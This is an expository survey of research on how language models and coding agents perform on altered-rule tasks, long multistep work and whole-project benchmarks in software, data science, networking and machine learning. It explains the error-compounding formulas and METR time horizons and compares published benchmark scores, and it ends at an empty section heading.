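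Two automated tests included OpenAI's early reasoning models, with conflicting results. In one, a model wrote an example or a non-example of a concept and later judged which it was. GPT-4o contradicted itself about 32% of the time, o1-mini 8% and o3-mini less than 2%. In the other, the model wrote new questions on a topic, wrote correct and slightly incorrect answers to them, and then graded the answers. The grades did not match what the model had intended about 23% of the time for GPT-4o and 33% for both reasoning models. The first result is probably the better guide to whether reasoning models use concepts consistently, because writing a subtly wrong answer on purpose is an odd skill to test.

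None of the 32 concepts came from computing, where models sometimes do better at using a concept than at stating it, as happened with He and colleagues' triplets problem and the Java exam at Tartu.

### Familiar tasks with altered rules

A model can also do well on a familiar task by reproducing a familiar pattern. Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023) tested for this in *Reasoning or Reciting?* by changing one rule in each of 11 tasks that models usually did well. For example, 27 + 35 is 62 in base 10 but 63 in base 9. The method of adding and carrying is the same, except that digits carry at nine instead of ten, so 7 + 5 leaves 3 and carries 1.

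The programming tasks used ThonPy, a language invented for the study that is identical to Python except that it numbers the items in a list from 1 instead of 0. In the list [5, 8, 2], item 1 is 8 in Python and 5 in ThonPy. The models had to predict what programs would output and write programs themselves. The table gives the percentage of correct answers under the usual and altered rules, with step-by-step prompts for the first two tasks.

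| Task | GPT-3.5, usual | GPT-3.5, altered | GPT-4, usual | GPT-4, altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adding two-digit numbers (base 10 or 9) | 99.0% | 9.8% | 98.2% | 38.6% |
| Predicting a program's output | 54.0% | 10.6% | 73.5% | 24.8% |
| Writing a program, where numbering matters | 68.9% | 25.1% | 82.5% | 40.5% |

Wu and colleagues also checked whether the models had adopted the new rule. GPT-4 passed about 90% of simple checks, such as naming the next number in base 9 or picking an item from a ThonPy list. GPT-3.5 passed only 26% of the list checks, so it may have scored low on programming because it never adopted the rule.

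Familiarity with the base seems to explain much of the drop. GPT-4 scored 74% in base 16 and 60% in base 8, both of which programmers use, but 56.5% in base 11 and 38.6% in base 9. GPT-3.5 scored only 17.7% in base 16, so the failed hexadecimal subtraction in He and colleagues' test is less surprising.

GPT-4's score in base 9 rose from 38.6% to 88.4% when the prompt included sixteen solved examples. Wu and colleagues emphasised that a gap remained, but the large rise suggests that GPT-4 could carry out most of the procedure once it had examples to follow. They concluded that reasoning and reciting can coexist on a continuum. The study did not test people, who might also make mistakes in base 9 if they had to hurry.

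Early reasoning models still had this problem. *Recitation over Reasoning* (Yan, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested models on 158 simple text puzzles in Chinese and on versions with a crucial condition changed. In one original puzzle, two cars 300 km apart drive towards each other at 60 and 70 km/h, and the model has to work out when they will meet. In the altered version they drive away from each other, so they never meet. OpenAI's o1 scored 86% on the originals and 30% on the altered puzzles, and o3-mini at its high reasoning setting fell from 86% to 25%.

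A model might reasonably treat the altered condition as a typing error, since few people ask when cars driving apart will meet. To test this, Yan and colleagues added a note telling the model that the question was correct and to take it literally. o1's score on the altered puzzles rose to 41% and o3-mini's to 31%, so treating the change as a typing error explains some of the failures but probably not most. *Rethinking RL Evaluation* (2025) reports a similar drop in a much smaller model trained by reinforcement learning, which rewards successful answers. The model's accuracy was 74.8% on ordinary problems and 41.2% when the rules contradicted what it had learned.

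Sharma and Chopra's newer *EsoLang-Bench* (2026) sets 80 programming problems in deliberately strange languages, such as Whitespace, where only spaces, tabs and line breaks count. The best models solved all 80 problems in Python and JavaScript. Among the strange languages, GPT-5.4 did best in Befunge-98, whose programs run in different directions across a grid. It solved only 9 of the 80 problems in that language (11.2%), all from the easiest group, even with the full documentation and up to five attempts with error messages. It solved none in Whitespace.

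The 89-point gap exaggerates the effect of unfamiliarity because these languages are also hard by design. Brainfuck has only eight commands, so even simple arithmetic takes many small steps, and an experienced Python programmer would find it difficult too. ThonPy isolates the effect of unfamiliarity better because it changes only one rule.

Agents have since found a way around much of the difficulty. In March 2026, the EsoLang-Bench project page listed a best score of 13.8% on Brainfuck, achieved by OpenAI's coding agent Codex with an interpreter to run its code. A follow-up by Sharma, Thorat and Chopra, *Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages*, let six agents edit files and run programs in four of the languages. Vaughan (2026) reports that the best and worst agents were 88.4 percentage points apart, so the best must have scored at least 88.4%,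 though it wasn't necessarily an OpenAI model.

*The Metaprogramming Reflex* (Vaughan, 2026) explains that the strongest agents mostly avoided writing the strange code directly. They wrote a program in a familiar language to generate it, then debugged that program. This still relies on what is familiar, but a sensible engineer would also do it.

### Evidence that models learn procedures

In *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Ruis, Mozes and Bae (2024) found evidence against one possible explanation of these failures, that language models store answers and look up the nearest one. For two models, with 7 billion and 35 billion parameters, they estimated which training documents had most influenced the answers to factual questions and to three kinds of simple mathematical problem.

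For factual questions, each answer depended on a largely separate set of training documents, which fits Kandpal and colleagues' finding that a model needs to see each fact repeated in training. For mathematical problems of the same kind with different numbers, a document tended to have a similar influence on each answer. The influential documents often demonstrated a method with a formula or code. Ruis and colleagues concluded that the models were combining general procedures rather than retrieving answers.

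If so, a model that has learned how to find a matching from enough examples doesn't need to have seen jobs A, B and C to match them to servers. *Procedural Pretraining* (2026) adds some support. It reports that training models on abstract, rule-based data before ordinary text improved their later learning of language, code and mathematics. Models can evidently learn something useful from procedures that contain no facts about the world.

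Ruis and colleagues studied fairly small models, simple problems and a sample of the training text, so their result may not carry over to ChatGPT on a software project. The result is still compatible with the altered-rule experiments. A model may have learned a real procedure for problems about cars that meet, and then apply it to cars that never meet. It would be using the wrong procedure for that problem, but could still handle new numbers well.

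### Whether personalising a question makes it harder

Teachers often personalise homework by giving each student different values. In *ChatGPT Solves All Tested Qiskit Homework Assignments*, Kaltchenko and Tiwana (2026) tested whether this stops ChatGPT from solving the homework. They wrote three introductory assignments for Qiskit, a toolkit for programming quantum computers, and used a number called a seed to generate each student's version. Students also had to run their code, submit results in an exact format and write short reflections.

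The researchers then acted as a student making minimal effort. They gave ChatGPT the whole assignment, ran its code and pasted back any error message. They ran 50 separate sessions for each assignment, and all 150 submissions passed the automatic grader. They kept full records of nine sessions, which used GPT-5.6 Sol at its medium setting on 16 August 2026. In eight of these, the code first stopped because an optional drawing library was missing, and one follow-up message fixed it.

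The first assignment shows why the personal values didn't help. Suppose a student's seed specifies the starting bits 0111 and flips of the first and third bits. The result is 1101, or 1011 if the seed also specifies reading the bits in reverse order. Every seed gives a different answer, but the assignment spells out the same steps for all of them. In the second assignment, students applied a quantum operation and then its inverse, so the expected output could be worked out from the input without running anything.

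This evidence is strong for the three easy assignments but weaker for personalisation in general. Each assignment had only one seed, which the researchers used in all 50 sessions. The grader checked the outputs and whether a reflection was present or long enough, but not whether every circuit was right. ChatGPT had also had little trouble with ordinary Qiskit exercises in earlier trials. Because scores were nearly perfect with or without personalisation, the test couldn't have detected a small effect from it.

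The altered puzzles suggest the same thing. Yan and colleagues told the puzzle writers to change more than the numbers, because models handle new numbers well. Changing the story around a problem may also matter little. *Evaluating Contextually Personalized Programming Exercises Created with Generative AI* (2024) describes most of its exercises as only shallowly personalised, and cites earlier work in which the context of a programming problem had little effect on how well students solved it.

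*Evaluating Code Generation of LLMs in Advanced Computer Science Problems* (2025) found that language-model tools often recognised which algorithm an advanced assignment needed but had difficulty adapting it to specific constraints. The tools tended to implement a popular method instead of following the instructions. The paper suggests that teachers add variations or constraints to known algorithms.

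In the server example, renaming the jobs and servers would not change the method. But if job A is already running on server 1 and the company never moves a running job, the textbook answer (A–2, B–1, C–3) breaks that rule. Job B has to wait, so only two jobs can run. A model that reproduced the usual algorithm would explain that algorithm correctly but give the wrong assignment.

*Can Large Language Models Help Students Prove Software Correctness?* (2025) studied students using ChatGPT with Dafny, a language for proving that programs are correct. It reports that problems resistant to language models were hard to design, even with the recommended techniques. The agents' progress with strange programming languages suggests that a constraint one model can't handle may be routine for its successor.

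Tasks are also harder for the model when they depend on private information it doesn't have, as with the Australian laboratory quiz. Supplying that information largely removes the problem, unless the material contains local rules or oddities, like the text labels in He and colleagues' PyTorch prompt.

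## Why errors build up over many steps and how checking changes this

A model may need only one correct step to explain a concept but fifty to complete a project. Even if none of the fifty is harder than the explanation, the project is more likely to fail because the model has fifty chances to make a mistake.

### Multiplying the chances

Suppose a project has n steps, each step succeeds with probability p whatever happened before it, and a single error ruins the result. Two steps in a row succeed with probability p × p, and all n succeed with probability

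P = pⁿ

If each step succeeds 98% of the time (p = 0.98), all fifty steps of a project succeed 36% of the time. A model could therefore score 98% on a quiz about concepts but finish only about a third of its fifty-step projects, even if it applies concepts as well as it explains them.

Setting pⁿ equal to one half gives the length at which success falls to 50%:

n = ln(0.5) / ln(p) ≈ 0.69 / (1 − p)

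If each step has an independent probability p of being correct, the chance of finishing a task without an error falls to 50% after ln(0.5)/ln(p) steps. This is about 34 steps at p = 0.98 and 69 at p = 0.99, so halving the error rate roughly doubles the number of steps. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, use the same formula to argue that short tests can make progress look slower than it is. For example, a rise in accuracy from 98% to 99% would hardly show on a quiz.

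Now suppose a test after each step catches and repairs four errors in five. The error rate per step drops from 2% to 0.4%, and all fifty steps succeed about 82% of the time.

| Success per step | 10 steps | 50 steps | 200 steps | Length at which success is 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 98% | 82% | 36% | 2% | 34 steps |
| 99% | 90% | 61% | 13% | 69 steps |
| 99.6% (98% with repairs) | 96% | 82% | 45% | 173 steps |
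| 99.9% | 99% | 95% | 82% | 693 steps |

In the Illinois control-systems course, ChatGPT scored 88.2% on short coding questions and 56.2% on project code. The formula would produce that drop if completing a project were like answering four or five of those questions correctly in a row. But the project graders gave partial credit, so the match may be a coincidence.

### Uneven and connected steps

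The figure of 36% depends on the steps being equally hard and independent. Without those conditions, an average accuracy of 98% per step could mean finishing anywhere from none of the projects to 98% of them. If 49 of the fifty steps always succeed and one always fails, such as reading a file that the model can't open, no project succeeds. If the model instead gets every step wrong in 2% of projects because it misunderstands the whole request, and makes no mistakes in the rest, 98% of projects succeed.

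Real errors also differ in how much harm they do. If the server-scheduling tool prints a misspelled heading, the assignments are still right. A misread memory column does more damage, but the builder can fix the file reader and rerun the rest.

A step can also become harder when the task around it grows. In *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, Ruiqi Zhao (2026) tested this with two freely available reasoning models on a task where a program could check each step. In four experiments, asking for twice as many steps made the models less accurate on the first steps, even though these were the same in the short and long versions. The longer lists of data in the prompt seemed to cause the largest part of the drop. The formula doesn't account for this because it uses the same p for short and long tasks.

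### Carrying out a plan that is given

A model can fail a long task because it chose a bad plan or because it made a mistake while carrying out a good one. Sinha and colleagues removed the need to plan. They gave models a dictionary that paired five-letter words with whole numbers from −99 to 99. In each turn they named a word, and the model had to look up its number and add it to a running total. If "apple" is 17 and "chair" is −5, the totals after those two words are 17 and 12.

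They first tested the Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families, which anyone can download, and had the models answer immediately, without written reasoning. All but the two smallest models were almost perfect on the first step. But within 15 turns the best model, Qwen3-32B, had made a mistake in more than half of its attempts. If accuracy were the same on every turn, it would have to be about 95.5% or lower to produce that result, so accuracy fell after the first step.

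To find the cause, the team then replaced the models' earlier answers with invented ones, some correct and some wrong. With a fully correct history, accuracy at turn 100 was still lower than at the start, so length alone did some harm. The more errors the history contained, the worse the models did. Much larger models, including DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, were nearly perfect at turn 100 after a correct history but still got worse after a faulty one.

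This second effect matters when somebody is trying to repair a project, though it would make no difference under the simple formula, where the first error has already ruined the result. Telling the models to check their own answers did not fully solve the problem, but deleting the earlier turns helped. A student whose ChatGPT conversation is full of broken code may therefore do better to start a new one with only the working parts.

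Reasoning before answering made earlier errors matter much less. The Qwen3 models with thinking switched on were about equally accurate at turn 100 however many of their earlier answers were wrong, even if all of them were. Sinha and colleagues suggest this is because training rewards success and because the reasoning from earlier turns is removed, so the model approaches each turn afresh.

In a separate test, the models added as many numbers as they could in a single reply while staying at least 80% accurate. GPT-5 with thinking, the only ChatGPT model reported, reached 2,176 numbers. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 reached 432, Grok 4 reached 384 and Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 120. By the formula, GPT-5's result corresponds to about one error in 10,000 steps.

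That is impressive for a model, which can make a mistake at any step, unlike a calculator. But a long sum is unusually easy for a long task, because the model can add the numbers in groups and combine the totals later. Programmers, by contrast, often can't tell what the next bug is until they have fixed the previous one. The researchers say that doing well on their task is necessary but not sufficient for long real-world work.

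### How long a task models can finish

Real projects don't come divided into equal steps, so METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures their length by how long a skilled person takes. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, assembled 170 tasks, mostly in software, which took people anywhere from one second to 30 hours. They ran each model about eight times on each task, with tools, and fitted a curve to the results:

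chance of success = σ(β × (log h − log t))

Here t is the time a person needs for the task, β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and σ is the logistic function, which converts any number into a probability and zero into 50%. The input to σ is zero when t equals h, so h is the length of task on which the model succeeds half the time. METR calls h the 50% time horizon. It measures the difficulty of the tasks the model can manage; the model itself usually works much faster than a person.

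GPT-2 (2019) had a horizon of 2 seconds, an early GPT-3.5 model 36 seconds, the first GPT-4 about 5 minutes, and o3 (April 2025) about 110 minutes. The horizon doubled roughly every seven months over those six years. Horizons at 80% success were four to six times shorter, so a model that can sometimes finish a two-hour task may be reliable only on tasks shorter than half an hour.

By 2026 the models were becoming too capable for the tasks to measure well. In January, METR (2026) expanded its set to 228 tasks and raised the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31. Even so, its time-horizon estimate of about 12 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours, according to Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026). In May, METR added a warning to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that measurements above 16 hours were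 unreliable.

METR added much longer tasks in November, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that length doubles roughly every 3.6 months, according to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), which credits the news site The Information.

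The trend in METR's time horizons is more certain than the individual horizons. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty in the human times, including failed attempts and guessed durations. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way. The human times also depend on who does the task. On a small set of METR's own software fixes, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the code's maintainers, and the models' success rates fitted the contractors' times better.

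The time a task takes a human is also an uneven measure of how hard it is for AI. Nguyen and Fithian (2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* and found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks were almost equally hard for AI. Progress from completing 3-minute tasks to completing 30-minute tasks is therefore a much smaller achievement than progress from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

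### Whether agents have a half-life

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, pointed out that METR's first results roughly fit the multiplication of step probabilities, with minutes of human work in place of steps. If the risk of failure is the same in every minute, success falls like the radioactivity of a decaying element:

S(t) = 2^(−t/h)

Under this formula, doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success, so an agent that succeeds at half of all one-day tasks would succeed at a quarter of two-day tasks. The formula also implies that the 80% horizon is 0.32 times the 50% horizon. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the measured ratio was about 0.25 (15 minutes to 59 minutes), which Ord considered close enough given the noise. If the formula held for GPT-5, whose 50% horizon was 2 hours 17 minutes, its 99% horizon would be about two minutes.

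People's success fell more slowly than this. They finished about half of the 1.5-hour tasks, which implies about 6% of the 12-hour tasks, but they finished more than 20% of those. Ord suggested that people may be better at correcting earlier failures, or that the graph may have mixed people of different ability.

In 2026, after others had fitted more flexible curves, Ord concluded that agents' failure rate probably falls as a task goes on rather than staying constant. If so, an agent that got through the first hour of a long project would be less likely to fail in the second. But Zhao showed that the curves can't establish that the rate falls, because a mixture of easy and hard tasks produces the same pattern.

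For example, suppose an agent has a half-life of one hour on half of the tasks and eight hours on the other half. It succeeds on 71% of one-hour tasks overall. A single constant failure rate would imply 6% success on eight-hour tasks, but the mixture gives 25%, because nearly all the long tasks the agent finishes are of the easier kind. Its failure rate therefore appears to fall as tasks get longer, although the rate is constant within each task.

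Much of GPT-5's failure on long tasks comes from particular tasks it can't do, rather than from random errors. METR normally runs each task six times. Among its tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third and had mixed results on the rest. If every attempt had been a coin flip, only about 3% of tasks would have had the same result all six times.

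### Tests, repairs and retries

Running a program gives the model information that it can't get by rereading its own code. When He and colleagues reported the PyTorch errors to ChatGPT, it fixed them. An agent can make such repairs without waiting for a person, so the assumption that no error can be repaired is much too pessimistic.

Models have had to improve at using that information. Kwa and colleagues read 31 failed runs by the November 2023 version of GPT-4 and 32 by o1. GPT-4 kept repeating an action that didn't work in 12 of its failed runs, while o1 did so in 2. o1 gave up too early more often, in 16 runs compared with GPT-4's 8, though its failures were on harder tasks.

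The timing of the test also matters. Consider again fifty steps at 98% each, with a perfect test and one retry. If the agent tests only at the end and redoes all fifty steps after a failure, the chance of success rises from 36% to 60%. If it tests after every ten steps and redoes only the block that failed, the chance is 84%. For the scheduling tool, this means the agent checks that the program has read the log correctly before writing the part that matches jobs to servers.

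These calculations assume that a second attempt at a task is as likely to succeed as the first, even after a failure, which GPT-5's results contradict. If the model always fails a third of the tasks, always solves another third and has a 50% chance on each of the rest, allowing one retry after a failure raises its success rate from 50% to 58%. If it had a 50% chance on every task, one retry would raise the rate to 75%.

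Checking can also introduce errors. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) notes that asking models to reconsider their answers can make correct ones wrong, and recommends counting both the errors repaired and the correct answers lost. Suppose the check that repairs four errors in five also breaks one correct step in a hundred. The chance of completing fifty steps drops from 82% to 50%, which cancels most of the benefit. Testing the code by running it is less likely to break correct steps than asking the model to "check your work", because working code normally passes.

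### A proof that a computer can check

Reliable checking can make much longer tasks possible, as a recent example from mathematics shows. In September 2026 OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. The proof shows that the equations can produce infinite speeds under a smooth outside force. Live Science reported that month, in "Why would you ruin your career?", that about 10,000 AI agents found the proof in 88 hours. If all of them worked throughout, that is about a century of agent time.

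Without checking, work on that scale would almost always fail. Even with an error rate of one in 10,000 steps, a chain of 100,000 steps would be correct only about once in 22,000 attempts. A proof checker is a program that accepts a line only if it follows from the axioms or from earlier lines by fixed rules. Because it rejects a wrong line where it occurs, thousands of agents can be wrong most of the time and waste only computing time, as long as one approach eventually passes.

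The checker can't confirm that the formal statement means what mathematicians intended, so people still have to read that statement. It also doesn't choose the approach. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says that OpenAI took up the method after hearing of his unpublished work, while OpenAI denies having seen it. If Buckmaster is right, the agents had some of the plan before they started, and the example is better evidence of their ability to carry out a long argument than of their ability to find one.

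### Work without an automatic test

Much less can be checked in a design justification. In the Illinois gyroscope report, a simulation could have immediately exposed the invented settling time of 2.3 seconds, but it could not have shown whether the chosen balance between error and effort was a good one for that machine. An engineer can defend several choices, and a bad argument for one of them doesn't cause a visible failure as faulty code can.

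When work can't be tested automatically, a person or another model usually reviews it instead, and will probably miss more errors than a test would. If each step has a 2% chance of error, a reviewer who catches one error in five raises the chance of getting fifty steps right from 36% to 45%. Models also get less training on work that is hard to check. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), reinforcement learning has driven the gains in coding and mathematics, where a program can check the answer, but is harder to apply where success is vague or slow to confirm.

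METR's November tests included some tasks that, like a student's design report, have no checkable answer. METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI, and its staff judged none of the results useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These tasks come from AI research, so they provide little direct evidence about performance on a student's design report.

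The difference appears within software too. METR found that agents' results dropped substantially when it judged their work as a whole rather than by automatic tests alone. Kwa and colleagues had rated their tasks for "messiness", which covers features such as limited resources and changing surroundings, and found that models did worse on messier tasks of the same length. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* points out that no model in the study succeeded more than 30% of the time on the messier half. Success rates were nevertheless rising at a similar pace on messy and tidy tasks.

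Data from inside the AI companies suggest a much larger gap. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared figures that OpenAI and Google published about their own research work with horizons extrapolated from benchmarks. At 80% success, the extrapolated horizons for matching models were 33 times as long as OpenAI's real horizon and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam's figures put OpenAI's real horizon at about 12 minutes.

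Part of that gap may come from tasks that nobody could have done, an objection Naam discusses. If more than a fifth of the requests at a given length are impossible, no model can reach 80% on them. METR removes broken tasks from its tests, but researchers at work often don't know in advance whether an idea will succeed. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI, none of the six models, including GPT-6.2 Astra, met the standard the group expects of its employees. Impossible requests are a less likely explanation for that result.

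## Benchmarks of whole projects in software, data science, networking and machine learning

Project benchmarks give an agent a large task, with files and tools, to complete alone. Unlike most of the course tests, they let the agent run and repair its code. GPT-5 still did far worse on them in autumn 2025 than on exam questions. It correctly answered 87% of the Iranian doctoral questions on data structures and algorithms, but solved only about 23% of the tasks in a leading software benchmark and fewer than 2% of a set of freelance projects. The gap has since narrowed a great deal for software that tests can check, but less for work that a client would judge.

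### Software

In short-program benchmarks such as HumanEval, the model writes a single function. SWE-bench (2023) gives an agent the complete code of a real program and a description of a bug or missing feature, and the agent has to fix the bug or add the feature. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains why this is harder. The program may have more than 100,000 lines, too many for the model to read at once, so the agent has to search for the relevant ones. The description often leaves out background that the agent must infer, and a change in one file may require changes in several others.

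*SWE-Bench Pro* (Deng and Da, 2025) describes a harder collection of such tasks, with 1,865 problems from 41 actively maintained programs. A professional might need hours or days to solve one. The original programmers' solutions changed about 107 lines in four files on average.

Suppose the job-scheduling tool from the earlier examples were one of these programs. A task might ask for a new rule that the tool must never move a running job. The agent would have to find the matching code, change the log reader to list the running jobs, and pass that list to the matching code. The grader then checks the rule with new tests that fail on the old code, and runs existing tests to check that everything else still works. The agent gets credit only if all the tests pass, so it would score zero if it added the rule correctly but broke the display of waiting jobs.

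GPT-5 had the highest score in September 2025, about 23%. In a later version of the paper, every model that Deng and Da ran in the same agent software still scored below 45%. OpenAI reported 55.6% for GPT-5.2 Thinking that December. The software company FullStack reports 80.3% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026. Companies often run their models in their own agent software, so some of this rise may come from improvements in that software.

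GPT-5's 64-point gap between the doctoral exam and SWE-Bench Pro also has several causes. The exam was multiple choice and GPT-5 could search the web, while the benchmark gave no credit for a nearly finished change. These differences probably don't explain all of such a large gap.

The best coding agents of June 2026 still solved fewer than 30% of the much longer software tasks in *SWE-Marathon* (2026). An attempt at one of these tasks uses an average of 27.2 million tokens, the word fragments that a model reads and writes. The result is only a rough guide to current models, because GPT-6 Astra came out three months later and the benchmark has only 20 tasks, so each one changes a score by five percentage points.

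### Data science

*DSBench* (2024) contains 466 data analysis tasks from ModelOff, a financial modelling competition, and 74 modelling tasks from Kaggle, a website that hosts data science contests. The analysis tasks involve long instructions and files with several linked tables. In a modelling task, the agent gets records with known outcomes and must build a program that predicts the outcomes of other records.

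The best agent, running on GPT-4o, solved 34.12% of the analysis tasks. On the modelling tasks, the best score was a "relative performance gap" of 34.74%. Despite the name, a higher figure is better. It is the average over all tasks of

max(0, (p − b) / (g − b))

where p is the agent's result, b is the result of a simple baseline and g is the best known result. If the baseline predicts 60% of outcomes correctly, the best known program 90% and the agent's program 72%, the agent scores (72 − 60) / (90 − 60), or 40%. The two published figures look almost the same but mean different things. An agent with 34% on the analysis tasks got two thirds of them wrong, while an agent with 35% on the modelling tasks may have produced a working program for nearly all of them.

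Those results are two years old. A newer benchmark, *AgenticDataBench* (2026), is also designed to locate the step at which an agent fails. In its example task, the agent uses monthly customer statistics to predict which customers will fall behind on a loan. The score is the AUC, the chance that the program ranks a random customer who fell behind above a random one who didn't. The benchmark also labels the skills the task requires, such as handling missing data.

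Missing data shows why the labels are useful. Suppose some customers have no statistics for the last three months. An agent that fills the gaps with zeros treats those customers as having spent nothing, and one that deletes them may remove people who closed their accounts because they were in trouble. Either mistake could lower the AUC by a few points without causing an error message, and the cause could not be identified from a single score.

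The closest evidence for ChatGPT's current models comes from scientific work. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, a product page from November 2026, reports a score of 68.1% for GPT-6 Astra on Terminal-Bench-Science 0.1, which tests agents on scientific research. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, Claiming Frontier Performance at Lower Cost* (2026), OpenAI said GPT-6.2 Astra scored 9 points higher than GPT-6 Astra on the same test. If the two companies used the same figure for GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.2 Astra scores about 77%.

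### Networking

To configure a network, an engineer translates requirements such as "the accounts office must be able to reach the file server" into settings for each device. NetConfEval, a 2024 benchmark, tests whether language models can do this. According to the summary of its results in *How Helpful is LLM Assistance in Network Operations?* (2026), GPT-4-Turbo was almost 100% accurate on simple translations but did worse when the requirements were complex.

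One reason may be that requirements interact, so a model can translate each one correctly and still produce a network that doesn't work. Suppose the accounts office needs to reach the file server but visitors must not. If both groups share a router, blocking all traffic from that router keeps visitors out but also cuts off the accounts office. The number of pairs of requirements that might conflict rises from 3 with three requirements to 190 with twenty.

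This is a cleaner comparison than most, because the subject and the kind of task stay the same while the complexity rises. But translating requirements is only one applied problem within an engineer's project, which also includes testing the network and finding faults. Newer benchmarks come closer to a whole project. NetLLMBench uses an emulated network to test the settings a model generates, and *NetConfArena* (2026) tests agents in a closed loop, where they can change a setting, see how the network responds and try again.

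Project performance in networking is hard to compare with conceptual knowledge, because GPT-5's networking score on the doctoral exam is based on only 20 questions and GPT-4-Turbo is a much older model.

### Machine learning

*MLE-bench* (Chan, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2024) tests agents on machine learning with 75 past Kaggle contests. An agent gets the contest description and the data, prepares the data, trains a model and submits a file of predictions (*Can LLMs Do Rocket Science?*, 2026). The easiest contests take a person less than two hours and the hardest more than ten. The agent has 24 hours (*AutoMLGen*, 2025), and the benchmark compares its predictions with those of the original contestants.

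The main measure is how often the agent would have won a medal. In a contest with at least 1,000 teams, a bronze medal requires finishing in the top 10%, while in the smallest contests the top 40% is enough. In October 2024 the best combination, OpenAI's o1-preview with an agent program called AIDE, reached bronze or better in 16.9% of contests. A medal is a much harder standard than a pass mark, since a student who finished in the top fifth of a large contest would miss the medal but probably still get a good grade.

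A medal is also weak evidence of understanding. *Measuring Data Science Automation* (2025) points out that scoring only the final result lets agents solve a task differently from people. An agent can try hundreds of settings and keep the best without a reason for its choice. *FML-bench* (2025) criticises MLE-bench for emphasising data management, experiment organisation and submission formatting, which may draw attention away from machine learning itself. This emphasis is partly an advantage when comparing projects with conceptual questions, since organisation and formatting are a large part of most real projects.

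*PaperBench* (2025) sets a more demanding task, in which an agent reads a recent machine learning paper and writes code from scratch to reproduce its results. A rubric for each paper divides the work into a tree of smaller and smaller requirements, each with a weight. The benchmark's makers checked these rubrics with the researchers who wrote the papers. A grading model marks each of the smallest requirements as met or not, and the score is the weighted total. Suppose the code counts for half of the marks, running it for a quarter, and matching the paper's results for the other quarter. An agent that writes 80% of the code correctly but can't get it to run scores 40%.

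In April 2025, o1 scored 24.4% in its best setup. On a subset of three papers, it scored 26.6%, while doctoral-level researchers given 48 hours scored 41.4%. *What Makes AI Research Replicable?* (2025) describes a cheaper version of the benchmark that grades only the code, without running it. On that version o1 scored 43.4%, so it was evidently better at writing suitable code for an experiment than at getting the experiment to work.

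*What Makes AI Research Replicable?* also notes that the agents in the original tests improved little after the first hour. This is probably no longer true of ChatGPT's models. In METR's November 2026 tests, which also drew on AI research, GPT-6 Astra could finish about a week of human work.

### Freelance projects

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tests AI agents on 240 projects that freelancers had already done for pay, including data dashboards, architectural plans, animations and small video games. Half of the projects took the freelancer more than 11 hours. The agent gets the client's brief and files. Human evaluators, rather than the original clients, then compare its work with the freelancer's and decide whether a reasonable client would find it at least as good.

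In October 2025 the best agent, Manus, succeeded on six of the projects (2.5%), and GPT-5 succeeded on four. Anthropic published much higher scores in November 2026, in a table that also covers expert questions and coding.

| | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Opus 5.5 | Claude Fable 5.1 | Claude Fable 5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam, with tools | 57.2% | 67.7% | 65.6% | 74.2% |
| FrontierSWE v2 (coding agents) | 65.5% | 62.3% | 56.3% | 69.9% |
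| FrontierCode 2.0 (coding agents) | 42.8% | 45.5% | 32.4% | 49.1% |
| Remote Labor Index | 20.8% | 21.3% | 17.9% | 41.3% |

Humanity's Last Exam uses very hard questions from many subjects to test expert knowledge and reasoning far beyond textbook concepts. GPT-6 Astra scored higher on one of the two coding benchmarks than on this exam, and lower on the other. So by late 2026, which score is higher depends mainly on the difficulty of each test.

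All four models scored lowest on freelance projects, but those scores also rose fastest. Between Fable 5.1 and Fable 5.2, the score on expert questions rose by 8.6 points, while the score on freelance projects more than doubled. Fable 5.1's low score on those projects was therefore probably not due to a lack of knowledge.

GPT-6 Astra and Opus 5.5 differ by one project out of 240. Fable 5.2 leads both by about 48 projects, far too many to be due to chance. Anthropic published these figures and has an interest in the result, though OpenAI also chose the tests for its own launch eight days later.

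Anthropic's table has no score for GPT-6.2 Astra, which was released after the table was published. At the launch, OpenAI cited Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark of multistep professional work. Newsroom America reports that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 5.2 points higher on it than GPT-6 Astra and 5.5 points higher than Claude Fable 5.2. These figures put GPT-6 Astra 0.3 points ahead of Fable 5.2, yet it completed only half as many of the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index. GPT-6.2 Astra's lead on Agents' Last Exam is therefore a poor predictor of its score on that index.

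### Why clients are harder to satisfy than tests

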